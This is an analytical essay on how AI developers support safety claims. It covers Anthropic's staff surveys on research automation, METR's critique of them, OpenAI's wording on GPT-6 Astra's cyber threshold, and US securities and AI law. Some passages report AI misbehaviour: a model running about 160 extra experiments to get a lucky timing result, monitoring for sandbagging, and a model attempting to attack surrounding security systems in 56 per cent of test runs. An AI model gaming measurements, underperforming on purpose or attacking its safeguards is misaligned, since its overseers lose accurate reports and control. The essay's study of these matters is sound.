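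Safety work at an AI developer often resembles this second case, because the staff specialise. The engineer who maintains a monitoring program may be the only person who knows that it misses messages when traffic is heavy. Pettigrew's verdict is therefore a poor guide to release decisions until the company finds out whether each doubter saw something that the others didn't. If a doubter did, the company should show the others what she saw and ask them again. If 99 people have seen it and still accept the claim, her doubt looks much more like a tester's slip.

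### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the fullest account of how a developer used staff opinions to reach a safety finding. Under its safety framework at the time, the company had to determine whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

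Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests to answer this question. It gave its models research tasks and estimated how long each would take a human expert. A model that fails at tasks a junior researcher does routinely cannot replace one, so failing was enough to show that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One test was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. The model fell short on a few tests. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed about 66 per cent of the complex test cases, short of the 90 per cent required.

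Opus 4.6 passed these tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Passing them also could not show that any model had crossed it, because the tasks were short and well defined, whereas a researcher has to manage weeks of ambiguous work. Anthropic called its case for ruling the threshold out "more tenuous than for any previous model", and wrote that the determination rested mainly on a survey of its staff.

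The company surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50 per cent chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In earlier surveys it had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

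Eleven of the 16 thought such a replacement unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views. According to the system card, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 of 16.

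The company had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as a warning. It wrote only that it would "broadly expect" a model past the threshold to receive many, across most or all of its internal research areas. The survey was also only advisory. The evaluation teams wrote a report, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, made the decision.

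If the determination was wrong, the immediate consequences were limited, because Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 to the standard the threshold would have required. But Anthropic also relied on the survey in its February *Risk Report*, which drew the much stronger conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### METR's review of the survey

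METR agreed with this conclusion, although it found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. It also accepted that Opus 4.6 was not at or very near the point of fully automating AI research. But METR relied substantially on evidence from outside the *Risk Report*, including its own evaluations of the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

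One of METR's main objections was to the answers that respondents could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic would have reported 0 of 16 even if all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 would be able to replace a junior researcher within three months. An answer that covers everything from 0 to 50 per cent cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting respondents give any percentage.

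METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The company named the safety level in the survey's title and told respondents in the opening lines that it would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues.

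It put the follow-up in the same category. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. The follow-up seems a more serious problem than this rating suggests, because Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so the number of those answers could fall but not rise. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one.

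One of the five never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". But in the *Risk Report*, the company had written, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR considered this inaccurate and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50 per cent. It dropped the complaint from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but allowed it without redactions.

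Two of METR's objections would have remained even if the survey had produced better answers. METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because its controlled trials with software developers had given it reason to distrust such estimates. It also thought that Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, research could become dangerously fast even if people still chose its direction. The company could therefore be wrong about the risk even if every respondent correctly said that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior colleague.

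### How the survey's role changed

Anthropic ran similar surveys for the models immediately before and after Opus 4.6.

| Model | Respondents | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Role in the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, among the model's heaviest users | None thought so | One source of evidence alongside automated tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Five gave positive answers, and Anthropic reported none after follow-up | The main evidence |
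| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it already could, and four saw a 50 per cent chance within three months | Secondary to an official's judgement |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the survey to supplement automated tests whose limits the model had only just reached. For example, the model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic could rule out that it had reached the threshold only if it scored below 0.6.

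The choice of respondents affected the results. Users of Opus 4.5 estimated that it had raised their productivity by 220 per cent on average. For Opus 4.6, a newer and generally stronger model, the average was 152 per cent. Anthropic described this as more modest than the results of earlier surveys of "superusers". The median was 100 per cent both times, but someone who compared only the averages might think that the company's models were becoming less useful.

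When Anthropic surveyed staff about Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not follow up the positive answers. It suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. This prediction of what respondents would have said shouldn't count as evidence of what they thought. Still, publishing the original answers was better than publishing only revised ones. The original answers were surprisingly similar to those for Opus 4.6, given that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. Different respondents, a changed idea of what junior researchers do, or chance could each explain the similarity, but the samples are too small to tell which did.

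By then the company had also changed the threshold. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model could therefore replace an entry-level researcher and still be well short of the threshold. Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed it was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company called the decision a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work.

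Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders, so it published some examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Outsiders can assess such examples, but Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems, so they cannot show how often the model does the work well.

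An official who talks to staff can question the reasons behind their judgements, which a vote count cannot do. If an engineer claims that the model could already do a junior colleague's job, the official can ask what she has seen it do and find out whether she has misunderstood the question. The case of the 100 log-readers calls for this kind of questioning. But the company's verdict then depends heavily on whom the official talked to and whom they believed, which outsiders cannot check.

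### The Condorcet jury theorem

A vote count can still be good evidence, and the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gives the conditions. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right is then

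P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of fifteen is right 95 per cent of the time.

Much of the gain disappears when people share their evidence. Suppose fifteen employees judge a model mainly from the same internal demonstration. There is a 20 per cent chance that the demonstration is misleading, in which case all fifteen are wrong. If it is sound, each of them is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each employee is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and asking a thousand more colleagues who saw the same demonstration would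 not raise that figure. Anthropic's respondents were probably somewhere between this case and full independence. They used the model for different work, but they worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same opinions about the model.

Incentives can do more damage, because they push everyone's mistakes in the same direction. Suppose that staff want the launch to go ahead, or don't want to be the person who stops it, and that 95 per cent of them judge correctly when a model has not crossed a threshold but only 40 per cent do when it has. For a model that has crossed the threshold, p is below one half, so the theorem implies that adding more staff makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority vote among fifteen staff would recognise such a model only 21 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2 per cent.

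The answers would still be informative if the company read them differently. Only 5 per cent of staff would answer positively about a model that had not crossed the threshold. If the company treated four or more positive answers out of 15 as a warning, it would catch 91 per cent of models that had crossed the threshold and raise a false alarm for less than 1 per cent of those that had not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for Anthropic's staff. But the example shows how a minority of positive answers, such as the original five out of 16 for Opus 4.6, can be strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

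### What a staff survey needs

A developer that wants to cite a staff survey in a safety case should therefore choose the respondents by a rule set before anyone answers, and report how long each of them has used the model and for what. Heavy and occasional users make different mistakes, so the developer should report their answers separately.

Developers should also break down the results by type of work. Anthropic asked its respondents about replacing an entry-level researcher in their own area, so the two who thought Opus 4.6 could already do this and the 14 who did not may all have been right about their own areas. Automating entry-level work in two areas would not amount to full automation of entry-level research, but it could still matter a great deal if METR is right that partial automation can also be dangerous.

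Respondents should answer before they discuss the question with each other or learn what their managers expect. Their evidence should also be as independent as possible. A developer could have each respondent spend a week attempting a different project with the model, so that one misleading demonstration could not affect all the answers.

Staff can give an unwelcome answer more easily when they are anonymous, but misunderstandings are then harder to clear up. Anthropic's survey could not have been fully anonymous, since the company knew which five people to contact. A developer could instead ask someone with no stake in the launch to keep the list of names and forward any request for clarification to all respondents, whatever their answers.

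All respondents have to answer the same question. Some of Anthropic's respondents had apparently answered a different one, and their answers should not have gone into the same total. A developer can reduce this problem by describing the job in detail, testing the wording on a few people first and asking for a probability. If it still finds confusion afterwards, it should reword the question, ask everyone again and publish both sets of answers.

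The developer should also decide how many positive answers would change its finding before it sees any of them. Otherwise it can always dismiss the number it gets as too small to matter. As the invented figures show, the right threshold may be far below half, especially if staff have reasons to prefer a negative answer. If respondents give probabilities, the developer can also set a threshold for those, for example by investigating whenever anyone puts the chance above 10 per cent.

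Finally, the developer needs a rule for handling disagreement with the majority. One person's doubt should not automatically block a release, since a company with hundreds of staff will nearly always have someone who objects. But each dissenter should be able to write down what they saw, and somebody should have to reply before the company reports the result. Under this rule, the two respondents who thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher would have recorded what they had seen it do, and why they changed their minds if they did.

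## What published safety statements assert, and how the law reads them

Small differences in the wording of a safety statement change what the developer has committed itself to. A developer that never tested model M could truthfully publish "we found no evidence that M crosses the threshold", which is a weaker claim than "M does not cross the threshold".

### Five kinds of safety sentence

One way to find out what a sentence asserts is to ask what would make it false. Most conclusions in system cards and risk reports fall into five kinds when sorted this way.

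| Sentence | It is false if | It can be true even if |
|---|---|---|
| M does not cross the threshold. | M has the capability that defines the threshold, whether or not any test revealed it. | The tests were poor. |
| We cannot rule out that M crosses the threshold. | The company's evidence already rules this out. | M turns out to be far below the threshold. |
| We found no evidence that M does X. | Somebody at the company did find some. | M does X constantly and nobody looked. |
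| M's safeguards are adequate. | They let through more harm than the standard of adequacy allows. | Attackers sometimes get past one of them. |
| The remaining risk from M is low. | The risk is higher than "low" means. | M causes a disaster that really was improbable. |

The second and third sentences are about the developer's evidence, and the other three are about the model and its effects. System cards contain both sorts, often close together. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made a claim about the model when it wrote that it had determined that the model does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which is roughly the ability to stand in for the few experts who could develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company also wrote that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "surfaced no instances of sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance on tests. How much this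 evidence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect sandbagging.

Anthropic used different wording again for a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons for people who have basic technical training. It said that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as though it does. Here Anthropic is reporting acceptance rather than belief, and its statement would be false only if it failed to act accordingly, for example by leaving out the protections that go with CB-1. This approach is cautious, but readers may learn less about what the model can do, because Anthropic said it may discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold when the necessary protections are already in place.

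Adding "we believe" to any of these sentences changes what would make it false. "The remaining risk is low" is false if the risk is high. "We believe the remaining risk is low" can be true even then, as long as the company believes it.

In 2025, developers began to rely less on statements about what their models can't do and more on statements about safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had been saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Within about three months, all four said that their most powerful models might have them, and that safeguards kept the risk down.

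The new claims depend on a standard, and the developer usually sets it. Anthropic said that it was highly protected against most attempts to steal its models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. But its security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process those weights. According to the same article, the company added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks without naming the kinds of attacker it had in mind. A developer can make a claim that its safeguards are adequate true by improving them or by lowering the standard, and the wording of the claim doesn't show which it did.

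### What a reader would need to check them

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims by the testing behind them and lists what an independent researcher would need to check each type. It asks NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require this evidence from authors.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
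|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts. | The prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model | The prompts, the raters' instructions and the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment | Training cut toxic outputs by 80 per cent. | The training set-up, the evaluation method and the original model | The reward model used in training, and the evaluation method |
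| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above the threshold. | The test protocol, its scope, and the threshold with its rationale | The protocol and the rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards). | The jailbreaks, the scoring rules and the principles used in training | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
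| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure. | The scope, the method, the scoring criteria and the raters' qualifications | A clear method, and any testers from outside the company |

The paper separates descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. It argues that the more consequential a claim is, the less published evidence supports it, a pattern it calls an "evidential inversion". Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but hardly anyone outside a developer can check how it got from its test results to "low risk". Vishwarupe and colleagues regard Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative case of disclosure so far, yet even there Anthropic redacted key sections of the model's risk report and relied substantially on its own internal methods.

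Some of the missing material is dangerous to publish. The paper proposes letting reviewers see it in confidence and, where even that is impossible, requiring a weaker claim ("right-scaling"). In an invented example, a developer has monitored its model for 90 days without any incident escalating, but cannot show anyone the records. The developer may mention the monitoring result as context but may not use it to justify release.

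Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require a scope statement for every claim. Authors would have to say which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which safeguards and other components were running, and what remained uncertain. The proposal covers only conference papers, but developers could include scope statements in their system cards now, since these need not reveal dangerous prompts.

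### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

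In under four weeks, OpenAI made four different statements about whether its model Astra had reached its Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule it out, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said "We now believe Astra meets" it. Two days later OpenAI released the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) dropped the reference to belief and said that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

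No two of these statements conflict. If Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold, the first would still have been true when OpenAI published it, the second and third could have been, and only the fourth would have been false. The wording also changed as the evidence did. By September, OpenAI could report that Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system after starting with an ordinary user's access.

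This evidence is impressive, but it is less than the threshold requires on a strict reading of the definition. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, whereas the expert trials OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

The gap matters less here than it would in a reassuring statement. If OpenAI wrongly calls a model Critical, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and delays a product, but if it wrongly denies that a model is Critical, it may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A developer can therefore reasonably announce a danger on weaker evidence than it would need to deny one.

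In its post of 1 September, OpenAI also said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent, so the claim depends on the other safeguards, such as automated classifiers and restricted access. The post gave no figure for how often an attacker would get past all the safeguards together.

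OpenAI was more careful about scope. In one test, it gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none, and OpenAI explained that the figures described behaviour without cyber safeguards, not normal use. The evidence behind a claim can also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix.

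### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk are harder to test than OpenAI's threshold because they use words such as "very low" without numbers. Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "Very low but not negligible" in February 2026. At the end of June, it rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models, and in July it rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low". In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 system card, the blogger Zvi quotes a longer version of the rating, which adds that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The card's executive summary omits this comparison.

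If "very low" covers any probability of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 and "low" starts there, the risk could rise ninefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, without changing the label. A further rise of less than a quarter, to 11 in 10,000, would then change it. A reader who follows only the labels would think the second increase was the important one.

By mid-August, Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low". This does not show that its July statement about Opus 5 was false. The risk may have risen since July, the July estimate may have been too optimistic, or Anthropic may have become stricter about what counts as "very low". By contrast, when Anthropic re-rated the risk its models had posed in February, it was correcting itself, because the old and new labels describe the same month.

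A rating can also be unsupported without being false. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It criticises the "very low" verdict because some behavioural measures may not capture what they are meant to, the model may recognise when it is being tested, and similar AI models did much of the judging.

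### Which "we", and what it believes

Most of these statements have "we" as their subject, and Pettigrew argues that nobody should use such sentences where misunderstanding is likely. His examples of Russia, the nurse and the pencil sharpeners illustrate some of his reasons. "The group believes p" leaves open which members the speaker means, what share of them must agree, and whether they must believe p itself or only the premises from which it follows. Even if each of these questions had only two possible answers, "We believe M is safe" would have eight meanings, not counting those that attribute the belief to the company's rules or conduct.

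Ambiguity is often harmless. "Bob went to a bank" rarely confuses anyone, because the context shows whether the speaker means a riverbank or a financial bank. Pettigrew thinks ambiguity is worse in statements about group beliefs, because hearers often lack the background knowledge to pick the right meaning and the possible meanings differ widely.

He compares them with generic sentences such as "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People will accept this sentence after learning that about 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the virus, but people who hear it tend to conclude that a large proportion do. They end up with a false belief although nobody has lied. Similarly, a journalist who learns that most senior officials in Bangladesh think an invasion is just might report that "Bangladesh believes" so. Readers may then conclude that most Bangladeshis think so, which could be false. Readers who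 already regard Bangladeshis as militaristic are the most likely to understand the sentence this way. They then treat it as further evidence of militarism, and become more likely to understand the next such sentence in the same way.

A developer's readers can be misled in the same way. Suppose seven of the ten members of the release board think M is safe, but most of the researchers who tested it are undecided. The company publishes "We believe M is safe", using "we" to mean the board. A customer who admires the company's researchers takes the sentence to mean that they examined M and were satisfied, so she trusts the company more. Her belief about the researchers is false, even though the sentence was true in the sense the company intended.

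Pettigrew weighs the benefit of avoiding such misunderstandings against the loss of a concise way to describe groups. He thinks the loss is small, because a sentence that the audience takes in the wrong sense was not conveying the right one anyway. He recommends saying what one means at greater length, or giving enough background to make it clear.

### Speaking for a company

This advice might help companies avoid blame. If nobody may say that a company believes something, it is harder to accuse the company of saying what it did not believe. Hyska describes two ways in which companies use the distinction between a group and its members, both taken from Lackey's book. Volkswagen shielded itself by blaming "a couple of software engineers" for its cheating on emissions tests. National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips that it sold to the US Defense Department, shielded its staff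 by accepting complete responsibility as a company and denying that any individual employee deserved blame.

Lackey's account of group assertion rules out part of the first route. *Group assertion* distinguishes two ways for a group to assert something. Its members can coordinate, as when two scientists publish a joint article, or someone with the authority to speak for the group can make the assertion. Lackey treats the second as more basic, and argues that a group can assert a statement that no individual asserts. When a spokesperson reads out "We believe M is safe", the company has asserted it, even though she is not giving her own opinion and perhaps nobody at the company would say it on their own behalf. Nobody at the company has to believe it either. As Hyska explains, Lackey holds that a person can authorise someone else to assert something for them, but not to believe it for them.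 A company's assertions therefore depend on whom it has authorised to speak, while its beliefs depend on what its operative members think.

In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia rejects the division of group assertions into two kinds, partly because he thinks it leaves some out. But a system card is clearly a group assertion on either view, because the company publishes it in its own name.

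If a company asserts that M does not cross a threshold and M does, its critics can hold it to account for saying something false without settling what it believed. They need to establish what it believed only to show that it lied. Lackey's principle about delegation also causes trouble for her here, as Hyska points out. People cannot authorise somebody else to intend on their behalf, just as they cannot authorise somebody else to believe for them, so by her own principle a company intends to deceive only if its members do. She then cannot say that the drug company whose spokesperson guessed wrongly about the opioid pill was lying.

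Pettigrew's advice therefore seems right for the detailed parts of a system card, as long as the company still makes the safety claim in its own name. Instead of "We believe M is safe", the developer could write: "M does not cross the threshold. Eight of the ten members of the release board judged this to be more than 95 per cent likely. Two put the chance at about 80 per cent, because the testers had only a week." This wording commits the company to the claim and lets readers see who judged it and how sure they were.

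Companies have a reason to resist changing "We believe M does not cross the threshold" to "M does not cross the threshold." If M does cross it, the second statement is false but the first may still be true, and under American securities law that difference can decide a case.

### Omnicare and the inquiry behind "we believe"

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered what a company asserts when it says "we believe". Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement that said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows investors to recover their losses if a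 registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But "we believe" does assert the fact that the speaker holds the belief. An opinion may also contain other facts. A developer's statement "We believe M is safe because outside experts tested it" would be false if no outside experts had tested M. The pension funds did not dispute that Omnicare was sincere, so the Court did not have to decide whose beliefs would make a company's "we believe" true.

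A sincere opinion can still mislead because of what it omits. An investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law can reasonably expect the company to have made some serious inquiry, so the statement can mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company need not disclose every fact that points the other way. In the Court's example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proves to be right. Investors must also read the opinion in context, including any hedges, and anyone who sues must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that made the statement misleading.

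By the same reasoning, "We believe M does not cross the threshold" would mislead if the developer had never tested M for the capability, or if the board had overruled evaluators who concluded that M does cross it, without telling anyone. If six evaluators were satisfied and one was not, the developer could probably omit her doubt. But the example of the lawyers assumes that all seven know the same facts. If only the doubting evaluator read the logs in which M misbehaved, her doubt is a much better reason to distrust the conclusion, and omitting it is harder to defend.

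Justice Scalia agreed that the funds' case should go back to the lower courts but objected to this part of the reasoning. He thought a company that states an opinion normally implies only that it considers its own inquiry adequate. He warned that under the majority's test, investors who lose money can always complain that the inquiry was not good enough. For safety claims, the majority's test is much more useful, because Scalia's would protect a developer that sincerely thought an afternoon of testing was enough.

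Later courts have also given companies some latitude. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had expressed optimism about approval for a new medicine but had not disclosed that the regulator had repeatedly raised concerns about the design of its trials. A federal appeals court found no liability, partly because the investors were sophisticated and knew that regulators and drug companies discuss such problems. A developer might make the same argument about criticism from outside evaluators, though public readers of a system card are much less likely than professional investors to know how such reviews go.

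*Omnicare* applies directly to registration statements, not to system cards. But if a developer offered shares to the public and wrote in its registration statement that it believed its models posed little risk, the rule would apply to that sentence.

### What a company knows

Omnicare's liability could depend on what it knew, and in a large company different people know different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of a reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The rule required American banks to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and the bank had failed to report 31 such withdrawals by one customer. Each time, the customer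 had handed a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than 10,000 dollars.

This differs greatly from group belief, which on Lackey's account depends on what a significant share of the operative members believe. Under the bank's rule, one clerk's knowledge is enough, and the company can know a set of facts that nobody has put together. In the earlier example, 100 employees each read a different part of M's logs, and none knows of more than one problem, but their company would know of all 100.

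Critics object that the doctrine can turn scattered innocent knowledge into a guilty mind. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, and the judge allowed it to do so if the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In a 1997 article on the case, Hagemann and Grinstein attack the idea of aggregate corporate knowledge and emphasise wilful blindness instead. Pettigrew applies their term to a tobacco company that arranges its procedures to avoid learning what its products do. Other courts have also been wary of the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, an appeals court refused to let the government combine what different employees knew to prove that a contractor knew its claims were false. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud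 case, another court looked to the state of mind of the officials who made or issued the statement.

Both approaches are flawed when applied to statements about safety. If only the signatories' knowledge counts, a developer can protect itself by keeping bad news from them. If everyone's knowledge counts, a developer may be said to know that M is dangerous because of two remarks, made in different offices, that no reasonable person would have connected. Wilful blindness is a better test because it depends on how the company arranged for information to travel. A developer would fail it by giving its evaluators no way to reach the people who sign the system card, but not by missing a subtle connection despite having a working channel.

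### False statements under California's and New York's AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Vishwarupe and colleagues borrow for their own definition of a frontier model. It bars these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation.

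The act defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage, in one of several listed ways. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. Most of the statements discussed here are probably about catastrophic risk in this sense, including "Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" and "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk". The rule about frameworks may be harder to apply. Anthropic, for example, has both a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its obligations under the act and a better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so a lawyer would have to ask which of the two a statement is about.

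The act exempts a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If the release board sincerely thinks M is safe because it never asked the evaluators, the company may have acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The result is close to *Omnicare*, and it reduces the need to decide what the company believed. A court could ask what inquiry a reasonable developer would have made before publishing, without deciding whether the good faith in question is that of the board, the signatories or the company as a whole.

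The exception also gives developers a reason to keep their claims modest. "We found no evidence that M crosses the threshold, in two weeks of tests on the version we are releasing" is much easier to defend as reasonable than "M is safe". But the first statement could still mislead if the developer knew the tests were too weak to find anything and didn't say so.

New York's legislature first chose a different test. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. Such a rule does not cover careless falsehoods, and its reach also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. A prosecutor would often fail if required to prove that one signatory knew the truth, but would often succeed if allowed to combine the knowledge of the whole staff. The governor signed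 the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

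## How a safety case should specify its claim and acceptance criteria

A court or customer has to work out what "M is safe" claims before judging whether the developer acted reasonably in publishing it. The developer can settle the meaning before testing the model by writing down exactly what it will claim and which results would meet that claim. If it waits for the results, it can pick a meaning of "safe" that fits them.

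### What a testable claim must fix

The top-level claim of a safety case should fix eight things:

- The version of the model and the tools it has. A model that can only write text may be unable to do harm that the same model could do if it could also run code.
- The users and the setting. Safeguards that defeat a member of the public may not defeat an employee who can change the model's settings.
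- The harm and its severity. People who disagree about whether a two-day banking outage is "serious harm" will also disagree about whether such an outage refutes the claim.
- The tolerable risk. A developer can hardly ever show that a harm is impossible, so it has to say how probable the harm may be.
- The confidence required. A few hours of testing and a year of testing might both suggest that the risk is below the limit.
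- The assumptions. If the claim holds only while a monitoring program is running, staff need to know that before they switch the program off.
- The period of validity. Users build new software around a model and attackers learn, so a claim that was true in March may be false by September.
- The decision that the claim supports. Evidence that justifies a trial with 50 customers may not justify publishing the model's weights, which the developer can never take back.

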